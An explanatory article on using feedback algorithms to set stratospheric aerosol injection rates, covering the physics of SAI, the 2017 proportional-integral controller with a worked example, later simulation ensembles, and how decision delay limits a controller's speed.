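# Letting algorithms steer stratospheric aerosol injection

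## What stratospheric aerosol injection is and which decisions it requires

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is a proposed way of cooling the Earth by keeping a thin layer of reflective particles in the stratosphere, the part of the atmosphere that begins about 8 km up near the poles and about 20 km up in the tropics. It is a form of solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the planet, which many scientists call solar radiation modification or management (SRM). The particles fall out of the air within a few years, so anyone who wanted the cooling to last would have to keep injecting them and repeatedly decide how much to inject and where. In computer simulations, a short algorithm already makes that choice once per simulated year, and researchers have begun to try machine learning for it.

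### From sulfur dioxide to a cooler surface

The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, and SAI would raise that share slightly. The change need not be large. Reflecting a further 1% of incoming sunlight would more than offset the radiative forcing from all the carbon dioxide that people have emitted so far, as MacMartin and Kravitz (2018), in *The Engineering of Climate Engineering*, point out. (Radiative forcing is a change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre.)

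Most studies assume that aircraft would release sulfur dioxide, the same gas that large volcanic eruptions throw into the stratosphere. There the gas oxidises to sulfuric acid, which condenses into tiny sulfate droplets. The conversion takes about a month, according to the Royal Society's policy briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025). Winds then spread the droplets across the hemisphere of injection within a few months. Stratospheric air drifts mostly towards the poles, so droplets released north of the equator tend to stay in the north, and those released at higher latitudes thicken the layer mainly towards the pole. Only injection near the equator spreads large amounts to both hemispheres.

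The droplets scatter sunlight, some of it back to space. Scientists measure the layer's strength by its aerosol optical depth (AOD), which indicates how much incoming sunlight it scatters or absorbs. The surface cools with a lag because the ocean has to cool too. In climate simulations, about half of the full temperature response to a sustained forcing occurs within ten years, and only about two-thirds within a hundred.

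The droplets sink and have a typical lifetime of one to two years, compared with days or weeks for particles lower down, where rain washes them out. "Lifetime" here means the time the concentration takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value, so with a one-year lifetime, less than 5% of an injection is left after three years. By contrast, about a fifth of any carbon dioxide emission is still in the air after 1,000 years. Injections would therefore have to continue for as long as greenhouse gas levels stayed too high, which the Royal Society thinks could mean many decades or even centuries. If they stopped abruptly, most of the warming they had offset would occur within a decade or two.

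Renewing the aerosol is a large industrial operation. According to the briefing, 1°C of cooling would require around 1,800 take-offs a day, each carrying 15 tonnes, compared with about 650 take-offs a day at London Heathrow. That is roughly ten million tonnes of cargo a year.

Volcanoes provide the best real-world evidence that sulfur in the stratosphere cools the surface. Mount Pinatubo put around 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, and the surface cooled by about 0.3°C at the peak. But an eruption is a single pulse. Under steady injection, new sulfur condenses on existing droplets and makes them larger. Larger droplets scatter light less efficiently and fall sooner, so each extra tonne produces less cooling. Simulations suggest that this loss of efficiency becomes serious only above 10 to 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. MacMartin and Kravitz warn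 that this part of the models will be difficult to validate fully before a deployment. Much of the case for steering by observation is that nobody can know in advance how many tonnes a degree of cooling needs.

### What the layer leaves alone and what it disturbs

SAI reflects some sunlight but doesn't remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. The ocean therefore keeps absorbing the gas and acidifying, which harms marine life as much as it would without SAI.

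Less rain would also fall worldwide with SAI than without it, and the drop would be larger than the one from an equal cooling through lower greenhouse gas concentrations. Where the rain falls depends on where the aerosol goes. Cooling one hemisphere more than the other pushes the tropical rain belt towards the warmer side, and volcanic eruptions that cooled the hemispheres unevenly have brought drought to the Sahel. Rainfall forecasts are poor for many regions. Lazard (2026) notes in *Planetary Power* that, for some places, some climate models project more rain and others less.

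In the stratosphere, sulfate droplets also warm the air around them and provide surfaces for the chemical reactions that destroy ozone. The warming alters the circulation there, which in turn alters weather on the ground.

Nearly all of this knowledge comes from climate models, which are physics-based computer simulations of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. A typical model divides the globe into cells about 100 km wide and computes temperature, wind, moisture and cloud in each. Droplets and clouds are far smaller than a cell, so modellers have to approximate them, and differences in these approximations are one reason models produce different results. Running a climate model takes a lot of computing time, so for quick calculations researchers build an emulator, a statistical or machine-learned approximation fitted to a climate model's output. An emulator runs in moments, but it carries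 over the errors of that model.

### The decisions

Most writing on the governance of solar geoengineering has dealt with research or with the question of whether to deploy at all. MacMartin, Irvine and colleagues (2019), in *Technical characteristics of a solar geoengineering deployment and implications for governance*, set out to describe everything that would have to follow a yes. They distinguish strategic decisions, which settle whether to deploy or how the outcomes fall on different people, from operational ones, which adjust a running deployment to what the climate does. The first kind they regard as largely political and the second as more technical. Sorted on that basis, the main decisions are these:

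| Decision | Example | Kind | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to start | Begin injections, or hold off | Strategic | Before deployment |
| What to aim for | Keep global temperature at its level in the starting year | Strategic | At the outset, with rare revisions |
| Where to inject | 30° and 15° north and south | Strategic at first; operational when the shares shift | At the outset, then yearly |
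| How much to inject | Tonnes of sulfur dioxide at each latitude | Operational | Yearly |
| How to respond to surprises | A volcanic eruption | Operational | Weeks |
| | An unexpected change in a region's rainfall | Strategic | Decades |
| When to end | A gradual phase-out | Strategic | Unknown at the start |

The aim of SAI can't be summed up in a single number such as 2°C, because two deployments can produce the same global temperature and quite different regional climates. Such a number works for greenhouse gas emissions, where lower is better for the climate across the board, so it can stand for many impacts. MacMartin and colleagues give a simple example of an SAI goal with three parts: a global mean temperature, a minimum extent of Arctic sea ice, and as little movement of tropical rain as possible. A program would need an explicit objective, which is the quantity it has to hold or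 optimise, with target values and weights that set how much a miss on one target counts against a miss on another. Unlike a diplomatic text, an objective can't leave those weights vague, and choosing them is a political act even when an engineer enters them.

Some surprises during a deployment call for a quick response and others for a slow one. If a large volcano erupted, the sensible response would be to cut injections within weeks, since the volcano would provide some of the cooling. It might also make sense to inject more in the other hemisphere to stop the rain belt from moving. An apparent change in one country's rainfall would be harder to attribute to the deployment, because droughts and floods happen anyway. In one simulation of a deployment that begins in 2020, the change in the trend of global temperature becomes statistically significant after about ten years, but the change in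 South Asia's annual rainfall is still not significant in 2100. A government under pressure after two failed monsoons would want an answer much sooner. MacMartin and colleagues therefore want institutions that can make some decisions quickly and deliberately slow others down.

They acknowledge that technical and political decisions can't be cleanly separated. A yearly adjustment that moves some of the injection from one hemisphere to the other is technical in form, but it also shifts rainfall. Still, they argue that politicians should agree on guidelines and then empower technical experts to make the routine adjustments, partly because any procedural delay lets the climate drift further from the target. They have human experts in mind, but guidelines precise enough for experts to apply the same way every year, whatever the politics, are already close to a computer program.

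### Why engineers call it a control problem

Control theory is the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems whose behaviour nobody can predict exactly. Its main tool is feedback, which means repeatedly measuring the result, comparing it with the target and adjusting the input. A household thermostat, for example, measures the air temperature and turns the heating on when the room is too cold, without any information about the insulation or the weather outside.

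In SAI, the measurement is the observed climate and the input is the injection rate. If the world is warmer than the target, the operator injects a little more the next year, and if it is cooler, a little less. The operator does not need accurate advance estimates of the forcing per tonne or the cooling per unit of forcing, as long as more injection reliably causes more cooling. The method therefore handles uncertainty about droplet growth rather well. It does not help with a region's rainfall where even the direction of the effect is in doubt, because the operator would not know whether to inject more or less.

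Unlike a thermostat, SAI has several settings, and the climate responds slowly to changes in them. MacMartin and colleagues compare this delay to that of a slow shower. A bather who feels no change turns the tap further, is scalded when the hot water arrives, and then overcorrects toward cold. Small turns and some patience avoid this, but so does recent information. An operator who waited ten years between adjustments would be acting on data that were on average five years old. MacMartin and colleagues recommend small, frequent changes, for example every year, and accept that some of these would respond to natural variability, the fluctuations that the climate produces without any human cause.

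MacMartin and Kravitz observe that regularly revising the injection rates is feedback, whether a formal algorithm or "some social process" does it. A committee that met every January to adjust the rates based on last year's temperatures would also be a controller, and it too could overshoot.

Treating geoengineering as a control problem is fairly recent. In 2012 Jarvis and Leedal published what they called a control perspective on the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project, in which research groups run the same geoengineering experiments on different climate models. Modellers first used feedback as a convenience, to find the amount of forcing that would hold a simulated temperature steady. Then, in the 2014 conference paper "Geoengineering: The World's Largest Control Problem", MacMartin, Kravitz and Keith reported the first explicit feedback loop in a fully coupled climate model, one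 in which the atmosphere and ocean act on each other. They chose the label because observation has to make up for uncertainty about both the forcing and the climate's response to it, and because someone has to choose how to distribute the cooling to limit regional disparities and side effects.

Early feedback algorithms adjusted only the brightness of the simulated sun. In a harder test, researchers tuned an algorithm on one climate model and ran it blind on a second. It still held the target temperature, and it tolerated errors of 50% in the assumed strength of the climate's response. A fixed schedule of dimming, worked out from the first model, missed the target in the second. By 2018 the most advanced simulations used a standard proportional-integral rule to adjust sulfur dioxide injections at four latitudes each year and hold three features of the temperature pattern. These are real successes,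 but the blind test shows only that an algorithm tuned on one model can work on another. Moving from a model to the planet is a bigger step. MacMartin and Kravitz list what makes controlling the real climate an unusual engineering task: people care about more outcomes than there are variables to adjust, responses unfold over anything from weeks to centuries, regional signals are weak, and a full-scale trial beforehand is impossible.

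As of early December 2026, SAI at a scale that would alter the climate remains a proposal. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 3 December 2026) starts from the premise that the world has not decided whether to use the technology. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two draft resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither, according to Lazard. Interest is growing, however. More than 250 people attended a climate intervention summit in Reykjavik in October, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), and the company Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles that it hopes to sell to governments, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* places "monitored cooling" after three phases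 of research, the last two of which would take at least four years each. ARIA, a British research funder, wrote in *Who decides?* (November 2026) that there is still no agreement on who would control a deployment, and named states and private actors as possible deployers. None of these sources mentions a public body that has proposed putting an algorithm in charge of injections, though one may have done so.

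## How a feedback controller sets the injection rates

In *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering to Meet Multiple Simultaneous Climate Objectives* (2017), Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues ran a climate model for eighty simulated years and used a short algorithm to control the injections. Once a year, the algorithm compared three temperature measures with their targets and then set the amount of sulfur dioxide to inject at each of four latitudes. Several later sets of simulations have used versions of this algorithm.

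The algorithm fits on half a page. It steered a far more elaborate climate model, CESM1(WACCM), which includes detailed stratospheric chemistry and tracks the sulfur as it turns from gas into droplets and then falls out of the air. The simulations covered 2020 to 2099 under RCP8.5, a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the work.

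### Three temperature targets

Greenhouse warming has a recognisable shape. The whole globe warms, the north warms more than the south, and the poles warm more than the tropics. Kravitz and colleagues chose one number for each of these features:

- T0 is the global mean surface temperature, with each latitude counted in proportion to its area.
- T1 describes the difference between the hemispheres. It is the same average, taken after multiplying the temperature at each latitude by the sine of that latitude, which is 1 at the North Pole, 0 at the equator and −1 at the South Pole.
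- T2 describes the difference between equator and poles. Here the multiplier is (3 sin² latitude − 1)/2, which is −0.5 at the equator, passes through zero near 35° and reaches 1 at either pole.

The targets were the model's values around 2020, which were 288.13 K (about 15°C) for T0, 0.76 for T1 and −5.98 for T2. T1 is positive because the Northern Hemisphere is warmer than the Southern, and T2 is negative because the poles are cold. Neither number is a direct difference between temperatures in two places. If the whole Northern Hemisphere were 1°C warmer than the whole Southern Hemisphere, for example, T1 would be only 0.25°C.

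An earlier experiment shows why the controller manages T1 and T2 as well as T0. In *Geoengineering as a design problem*, Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2016) raised carbon dioxide by 1% a year in a related model and offset the warming by dimming the simulated sun. They measured deviations from preindustrial values by their root-mean-square, which gives large deviations extra weight. T1 deviated by 0.16°C with no dimming and by 0.19°C with uniform dimming that held only T0, so fixing the global mean had made the balance between the hemispheres slightly worse. When the controller also varied the dimming by latitude to hold T1 and T2, the deviation in T1 fell to 0.08°C and the deviation in T2 fell from 0.14°C to 0.05°C.

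### Finding out how the model responds

To design a feedback rule, engineers need at least a rough idea of what each adjustment does. They get this through system identification, which means disturbing the system in a known way and measuring the response.

For the dimmed sun, Kravitz and colleagues varied the sunlight in a wave, by up to 1% either way, with a period of about 31 years. After two full cycles, they measured the size of the resulting temperature wave and how far it lagged behind the sunlight. Natural variability made these estimates uncertain. For the weakest relationship, between the equator-to-pole pattern of dimming and T2, the standard error was about 60% of the estimate. The controller they built from these estimates still met its targets.

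Aerosols add a step, because the injected gas has to become droplets and the winds have to spread them before anything cools. The 2017 controller drew on a set of ten-year test runs with different amounts of sulfur dioxide injected at different latitudes and heights. Tilmes, Richter and colleagues (2018) count 42 of these runs in *CESM1(WACCM) Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering Large Ensemble Project*. The researchers used the results to choose four injection points, at 30°S, 15°S, 15°N and 30°N, all about 5 km above the bottom of the stratosphere. Injecting the same amount of gas about 1 km above that boundary had cooled the surface less.

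Different mixtures of the four injections produce different distributions of aerosol. Kravitz and colleagues described each distribution as the sum of three patterns that match the three temperature measures:

AOD at a given latitude = ℓ0 + ℓ1 × sin(latitude) + ℓ2 × (3 sin² latitude − 1)/2

Here ℓ0 is a uniform layer over the whole globe. A positive ℓ1 moves aerosol north and a negative one moves it south, while ℓ2 thickens the layer near both poles and thins it in the tropics. The test runs showed how strongly each pattern affects each temperature measure. The table shows the size of the change in °C per unit of AOD.

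| Aerosol pattern | T0 | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, uniform | 5.26 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| ℓ1, towards the south | 0.49 | 1.52 | 0.42 |
| ℓ1, towards the north | 0.42 | 1.50 | 0.28 |
| ℓ2, towards both poles | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

A uniform layer changes all three measures. Moving aerosol between the hemispheres mainly affects T1 and T2, and thickening it near the poles mainly affects T2. Kravitz and colleagues treated the other effects as negligible.

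This lopsidedness makes the problem much easier because the controller can solve for the three unknowns one at a time. It chooses ℓ0 to correct T0, then ℓ1 to correct T1 while allowing for ℓ0's effect on T1, and finally ℓ2 to correct T2 while allowing for the effects of both. Engineers call this procedure sequential loop closure.

### The feedforward

The controller bases part of the injection on a forecast of warming. In the run without SAI, T0 rose by 0.0595°C a year. One unit of uniform AOD lowers T0 by 5.26°C, so uniform AOD has to increase by 0.0595 ÷ 5.26, or about 0.011, each year to offset that warming.

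That layer also lowers T1, because it cools the north more than the south. Greenhouse gases raise T1 by 0.0056°C a year, and the thickening layer lowers it by 0.011 × 1.23, or about 0.0135°C. The aerosol overcompensates by 0.0079°C, so some of it has to move south. Dividing 0.0079 by 1.52 gives an ℓ1 of about −0.005 for each year of the deployment.

For ℓ2, similar arithmetic gave Kravitz and colleagues 0.0102 a year, but they had to reduce it to 0.006. Aircraft can add aerosol but can't remove it, so none of the four injection rates can be negative. This means ℓ0 must be at least as large as ℓ2 plus the absolute value of ℓ1. Since ℓ0 grows by 0.011 a year and ℓ1 takes up 0.005 of that, only 0.006 is left for ℓ2.

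The feedforward in year t of the deployment is therefore ℓ0 = 0.011t, ℓ1 = −0.005t and ℓ2 = 0.006t. It assumes that the response to aerosol is proportional and never changes, and that the operator knows the future path of emissions. The second assumption held in the experiment because the run without SAI already existed. For a real deployment, Kravitz and colleagues suggested revising the forecast every year as expectations about emissions change.

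### The feedback

The feedback handles whatever the forecast gets wrong. After each simulated year, the program subtracts the target from the model's value of T0, T1 and T2. A positive T0 error means that the world is too warm. A proportional-integral (PI) rule then computes a correction to each aerosol pattern from the latest error and from the sum of all the errors so far, including the latest. It multiplies each of these by a gain, a constant that fixes how strongly the controller responds. In the 2017 version, the corrections were:

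Δℓ0 = 0.028 × (sum of T0 errors) + 0.028 × (latest T0 error)

Δℓ1 = 0.13 × (sum of T1 errors) + 0.13 × (latest T1 error) − 0.75 × Δℓ0

Δℓ2 = 0.39 × (sum of T2 errors) + 0.39 × (latest T2 error) − Δℓ1 − Δℓ0

The term with the latest error responds promptly but disappears as soon as the error does. If the forecast were permanently too low, a controller with only that term could keep the extra aerosol in place only while some error remained. The sum avoids this problem because it keeps growing as long as the world is too warm and holds its value once the error is gone, so the injections stay at the level that removed the error.

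The terms at the ends of the second and third lines correct for cross-effects. Thickening the uniform layer also lowers T1, so the controller moves some aerosol south at once instead of waiting a year or more for the error to appear. The third line likewise reduces ℓ2, because a thicker uniform layer already cools the poles more than the tropics. It also accounts for the influence of ℓ1 on T2, though Kravitz and colleagues conceded in 2016 that the physical basis of that influence is less obvious.

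Kravitz and colleagues derived the gains from the dimmed-sun experiment, where they had aimed for errors to shrink with a time constant of about five years, a compromise between correcting too slowly and overreacting. That corresponds to a rate of 0.2 a year. They had measured a response in T0 of roughly 0.7°C for each 1% of dimming, and dividing 0.2 by 0.7, with a small adjustment for the term with the latest error, gives a gain of 0.28. One unit of AOD has about ten times the forcing of a 1% dimming (23 watts per square metre against 2.4), so they divided every gain by ten for aerosols.

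### One yearly update, step by step

This example applies the constants of the 2017 controller to an invented year. In year 10 of the deployment, the feedforward gives ℓ0 = 0.11, ℓ1 = −0.05 and ℓ2 = 0.06. Suppose the latest value of T0 is 0.2°C above its target and there is no other error, past or present.

With only one year of error, the sum of the T0 errors and the latest T0 error are both 0.2. The corrections are therefore:

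Δℓ0 = 0.028 × 0.2 + 0.028 × 0.2 = 0.0112

Δℓ1 = −0.75 × 0.0112 = −0.0084

Δℓ2 = 0.0084 − 0.0112 = −0.0028

Adding these to the feedforward gives ℓ0 = 0.1212, ℓ1 = −0.0584 and ℓ2 = 0.0572. The absolute values of ℓ1 and ℓ2 add up to 0.1156, which is less than ℓ0, so no injection rate will be negative. The difference, 0.0056, is the part of the uniform layer that ℓ1 and ℓ2 don't take up.

Fixed coefficients from the test runs convert the patterns into teragrams (Tg) of sulfur dioxide a year, where one teragram is a million tonnes. Because ℓ1 is negative here, its absolute value, 0.0584, enters the formulas for the two southern points but not those for the northern points.

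| Injection point | Calculation | Feedforward alone (Tg a year) | After the update (Tg a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30°S | 20 × 0.0584 + 40 × 0.0572 | 3.40 | 3.46 |
| 15°S | 30 × 0.0056 + 45 × 0.0584 | 2.25 | 2.80 |
| 15°N | 30 × 0.0056 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 30°N | 40 × 0.0572 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Total | | 8.05 | 8.71 |

Total injection rises by about 8%, and nearly all of the increase goes to 15°S. Injection at 30°N falls slightly even though the world is too warm, because the correction for cross-effects prevents overcooling in the north.

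The response is also cautious. According to the influence table, thickening a uniform layer by 0.0112 would eventually lower T0 by about 0.06°C, less than a third of the error. If T0 were still 0.2°C too warm a year later, the sum would have grown to 0.4 and Δℓ0 would rise to 0.0168. If T0 had returned to its target instead, Δℓ0 would halve to 0.0056 and stay there until a new error appeared. The rule cannot distinguish warmth caused by an underestimate of greenhouse warming from warmth caused by a passing El Niño, the natural warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, so it responds to both in the same way.

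### Eighty simulated years

Over the whole run, the root-mean-square errors were 0.19°C for T0, 0.06°C for T1 and 0.04°C for T2. Without SAI, the same model warmed by nearly 5°C. If the temperature difference were uniform across each hemisphere, an error of 0.06°C in T1 would correspond to about a quarter of a degree between north and south. Part of the error in T0 is natural variability. In the later simulations by Tilmes and colleagues, runs without injections that differed only in their starting conditions varied from one another by about 0.11°C in any given year.

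By the last year, the controller was injecting 51 Tg of sulfur dioxide to hold these targets, mostly at 30°N and 30°S. Global mean AOD reached 0.52, compared with a peak of about 0.2 after the Pinatubo eruption in a similar model. These values are high largely because emissions under RCP8.5 keep rising and SAI has to offset all the warming after 2020.

The forecast was poor. After the run, Kravitz and colleagues worked out the feedforward that would have matched what the controller actually did. The uniform layer needed to grow by 0.0079 a year, compared with the 0.011 they had predicted, and the shift towards the south should have been about one-twentieth of what they had planned. They attribute the error to the length of the test runs. The Southern Ocean barely cools in ten years, so the tests made the south look much harder to cool than it was. For the first couple of decades, the southern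 injections were close to the prediction. Then the slow response of the deep ocean took over, and the controller cut the southern injections well below the planned path. At 15°S, where the plan called for a steadily growing amount, it eventually injected very little.

The study's best evidence for using feedback is probably that the controller corrected a mistake nobody had noticed beforehand. A fixed schedule based on the same tests would have injected far too much in the south. The controller corrected this without any information about the Southern Ocean. But the mistake was easier to correct because more aerosol still meant more cooling, and the algorithm was working in the same model its numbers came from. Kravitz and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in a second model, and they stressed that this limits any claim of robustness.

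The cooling was also closer to proportional to the injection rate than in many earlier studies that injected at the equator. Each additional teragram a year cooled the world by about 0.1°C, up to 51 Tg a year. Kravitz and colleagues had reason to expect this, because winds quickly carry aerosol from 30° towards the poles, which limits the loss of efficiency from droplet growth. But they warn that the model may miss some of this growth because it sorts droplets into three size classes of fixed width. They also regard the model's results at such high injection rates as suspect.

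### What the controller left alone

The controller's targets were annual averages, so it could meet them without restoring each season. At high latitudes, aerosol can cool only while the sun is up, whereas greenhouse gases warm all year and most in winter. To bring the annual average back to its 2020 value, the controller had to overcool the summers to offset winters that stayed too warm. September Arctic sea ice grew beyond its 2020 extent. Without SAI, it had vanished by about 2050.

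Global rainfall fell below its 2020 level but stayed above its preindustrial level. For about 25 years, the tropical rain belt also lay further south than in the run without SAI. Kravitz and colleagues didn't test whether chance could explain this shift. They had included T1 partly to keep the rain belt in place, and they concluded that anyone who cares about the belt should make its position a separate target.

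Although the controller held three global numbers at their targets, parts of Eurasia and the North Pacific were warmer than in 2020, and northern Canada and the Arctic were cooler. None of these regional differences was statistically significant, but with only one run, there was little chance of telling a small lasting change from natural variability.

Tilmes and colleagues removed much of that ambiguity with the Geoengineering Large Ensemble (GLENS). They ran the 2017 design 20 times from slightly different starting conditions, each with its own controller. Averaged over the 20 runs, most of the regional temperature changes were statistically significant but modest. They were below 1°C in most regions and below 2°C everywhere, compared with up to 10°C in the same scenario without SAI. The aerosol also affected something outside the three targets, warming the lower tropical stratosphere by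 around 10°C by the end of the century.

### Larger ensembles and simpler controllers

The 20 controllers in GLENS behaved much alike. By the end of the century they were injecting an average of 52 Tg a year, about 80% of it at 30°N and 30°S. Tilmes and colleagues equate the total with five Pinatubo eruptions a year, though the Royal Society's higher estimate for Pinatubo would make it about three and a half. Most of the remainder went to 15°N and very little to 15°S, again the opposite of the feedforward estimate. The team had updated the model's land component since 2017 but kept the old feedforward, so the controllers had to reach the new balance through feedback.

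The controllers didn't quite meet all their targets. T0 stayed on target, but after 2040 T1 was slightly too high on average because the feedback never caught up with the growing forcing. This is a known weakness of PI rules, which completely remove a constant disturbance but lag behind one that grows steadily. Only a better forecast or higher gains can reduce the lag. T2 drifted further as the injections increased, and by the end of the century it had changed by about 15% as much as it would have without SAI. Tilmes and colleagues explain that the controllers prioritized the balance between hemispheres and could not quite meet all three targets at once. The ban on negative injections probably contributed, since using aerosol to correct the imbalance between hemispheres leaves less room for ℓ2.

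So even three targets can be hard to meet with four injection points. No one knows how many features of the climate SAI could hold at the same time. In 2018, MacMartin and Kravitz were confident only that the number is at least three, though they were fairly sure it is below 100.

Some later designs use fewer targets. In the current protocol of the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project, models inject equal amounts at 30°N and 30°S and adjust a single rate to hold the global mean temperature. Hirasawa, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *G6-1.5K-MCB*, report that this produces a climate similar to the one from a controller with four latitudes and is much easier to set up and compare across models. If that holds up, more of the benefit of the 2017 design came from choosing good latitudes than from adjusting the rate at each one separately. With a single rate, however, the operator could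 not correct the balance between the hemispheres if it began to drift.

Researchers have also applied the method to marine cloud brightening, a different form of solar geoengineering in which ships or other platforms would spray fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean. The salt gives the clouds more and smaller droplets, so they reflect more sunlight. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the first feedback controller for it in *First simulations of feedback algorithm‐regulated marine cloud brightening*. They used data from existing simulations for system identification, then had the algorithm set the area of cloud to brighten each year to limit warming to 1.5°C above preindustrial levels under an intermediate emissions scenario.

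The controller held the global mean temperature, its only target, though it took longer to converge than intended. The regional side effects of brightening tropical clouds remained. According to Hirasawa and colleagues, the tropical Pacific cooled too much, and parts of the Pacific further from the equator warmed more than they would have without the intervention. In a preprint of the same study, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) also suggested that two brightening programmes with similar global temperatures could have different Arctic sea ice, depending on whether the brightening had grown gradually or been constant from the start.

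Hirasawa and colleagues then moved the spraying to the middle latitudes, where it cools more evenly, and tried it in three climate models. In two of them, a PI controller set the spray rate every year. In the third, UKESM1.1, the researchers adjusted it by hand at the end of each decade. Feedback kept the global mean temperature within 0.2°C of the target in all three models, even though the amount of salt sprayed by 2085 ranged from about 5 Tg a year in one model to about 100 Tg in another, partly because the models used particles of different sizes. The UKESM1.1 result shows that people can do the controller's job by hand, at least in a model and with a single target.

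The forecasts in these experiments erred in different directions. In all three models, a spraying schedule fixed in advance overcooled the world in the second half of the century. The 2017 forecast for SAI had also been too high. In ARISE-SAI, a more recent set of simulations, the forecast was too low throughout the century, and in the experiment by Lee and colleagues it failed early on but was reasonable later. Hirasawa and colleagues conclude that such errors are hard to anticipate and that regular readjustment, by algorithm or by hand, is necessary.

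One of their models also shows how a controller can spread a regional problem. In CESM2.1, greenhouse warming weakens the Atlantic current that carries heat northwards, so part of the North Atlantic hardly warms. Cloud brightening cooled that region further, along with Europe. This lowered the global mean temperature, so the controller sprayed less, and South America, southern Africa, South Asia and Australia stayed warmer than intended even though the global mean was on target throughout.

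## How quickly a controller can respond

A controller that reacts strongly to every warm year can make the climate less steady, because the cooling arrives after part of the warmth has passed by itself and then deepens the next cold spell. In *Dynamics of the coupled human-climate system resulting from closed-loop control* (2013), MacMartin, Kravitz, Keith and Jarvis worked out how fast a controller can safely respond. They used a climate model simple enough to solve on paper, then checked its predictions in a full climate model.

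### A climate in two equations

The simple model is a box-diffusion model. The "box" is a thin surface layer that warms and cools quickly, and below it lies a very deep ocean into which heat slowly spreads:

C × dT/dt = F − λT + β × ∂Td/∂z (at the top of the deep ocean)

∂Td/∂t = κ × ∂²Td/∂z²

T is the change in global mean surface temperature and F is the radiative forcing. C is the heat capacity of the surface layer, the energy needed to warm it by a degree. λ is the extra energy the planet loses for each degree of warming. Td is the temperature change in the deep ocean at depth z, and κ describes how readily heat spreads downwards. The term with β is the heat that passes between the surface and the deep ocean.

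To find the constants, the researchers fitted the model to runs of HadCM3L, a full climate model, in which the simulated sun brightened and dimmed by 1% in cycles of different lengths. The best fit has λ = 1.2 watts per square metre per °C and C = 3.2 million joules per square metre per °C, the heat capacity of less than a metre of water. The timescale τ = β²/(λ²κ), which combines the ocean constants, is 13 years. C is small because the diffusion part of the model already accounts for most of the heat the upper ocean takes up.

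With these values, a steady forcing of 1 watt per square metre eventually changes the temperature by about 0.8°C, and a quarter of that change comes within the first year.

### The sensitivity function

Engineers often study such a system by asking how it responds to waves of different lengths. For the box-diffusion model the answer is a single formula, called a transfer function:

G(s) = 1 / (λ + λ√(τs) + Cs)

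For a wave, s is iω, where i is the square root of −1 and ω is 2π divided by the wave's period. G is then a complex number whose size is the temperature change per unit of forcing and whose angle shows how far the temperature lags behind the forcing. If the forcing rises and falls every eight years, the temperature changes by only about 0.2°C per watt per square metre and lags by nine or ten months.

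The controller also has a transfer function, K(s) = kp + ki/s. This is the proportional-integral rule from the previous section, where kp is the gain on the latest error and ki is the gain on the sum of past errors.

Now let D be every forcing that the feedforward has failed to offset, including the random pushes that produce natural variability. Without feedback, the temperature error is G × D. With feedback, the controller adds a forcing of −K × error, so the error becomes G × (D − K × error). Solving for the error gives G × D / (1 + GK). Feedback has therefore multiplied the original error by

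S = 1 / (1 + GK)

This is the sensitivity function, S, which is unrelated to climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide). Feedback halves the fluctuation where the size of S is 0.5 and makes it 20% larger where the size of S is 1.2.

For slow changes, such as decades of greenhouse warming, ki/s is large and S is close to zero, as intended. For very fast changes, GK is small, so S is close to 1 and feedback makes little difference. Between these extremes, the lags add up to about half a cycle, which makes GK negative. If GK is −0.375, for example, S is 1/0.625, or 1.6, and the feedback enlarges the fluctuations it was supposed to reduce.

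Better tuning can move this problem but can't remove it. For any real controller, the logarithm of the size of S, added up over all frequencies, comes to zero:

∫ log|S(iω)| dω = 0, for ω from zero to infinity

Damping counts as negative in this sum and amplification as positive, so damping in one range of frequencies must be balanced by amplification in another. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise elsewhere. A controller that corrects errors sooner damps a wider range of frequencies, so it causes more amplification at the others.

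### What a year of delay costs

MacMartin and colleagues supposed that someone revises the forcing every N years using the average temperature over the previous N years. The data are then N/2 years old on average at each decision. Each decision stays in force for N years, which adds another N/2 years to the delay on average, for a total of about N years.

The researchers measured a controller's speed by its response time, the time it takes to close about 63% of a gap between the actual temperature and the target. They then looked for the fastest controller that kept amplification below a chosen limit even at the worst frequency.

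| Limit on amplification | Fastest response, yearly decisions | Fastest response, decisions every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 10% | 6.7 years | 11 years |

Waiting an extra year between decisions therefore adds about three or four years to the response time. Kravitz and colleagues gave their controllers a five-year time constant, which falls between the two figures for yearly decisions.

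According to this analysis, it is a mistake to average several years of data before acting in order to avoid responding to noise. The sum of past errors already does the averaging, and waiting only makes the information older. An operator who worries about noise should lower the gains and keep deciding every year. A better feedforward also helps, because it leaves less for the feedback to correct.

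Delay also limits gain in systems other than the climate. *The role of communication delays in the optimal control* (2025), a theoretical study of networked systems, reports that gains must stay below a ceiling when there is a delay, but have no such ceiling without one.

### The test in a full climate model

The researchers then tried four controllers in HadCM3L, with high or low gains and decisions every year or every two years. The high-gain controllers dimmed the sun by 1.2% for each degree of current error and a further 1.8% for each degree in the running total of errors. The low gains were half as large. Greenhouse gases followed RCP4.5, a scenario with moderate emissions. Starting in 2040, the controllers used feedback without feedforward to return the global mean temperature to its 2020 level.

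All four controllers reached the target, and those with high gains reached it sooner. But with high gains and decisions every two years, the temperature kept swinging around the target. A cold spell led the controller to dim the sun less. By the time that took effect, the world was too warm, so the controller dimmed the sun more, and the cycle began again. The simple model had predicted this, with swings that had a period of six to seven years amplified most. The swings were larger over land than over the ocean, and nobody knows how they would affect people or ecosystems.

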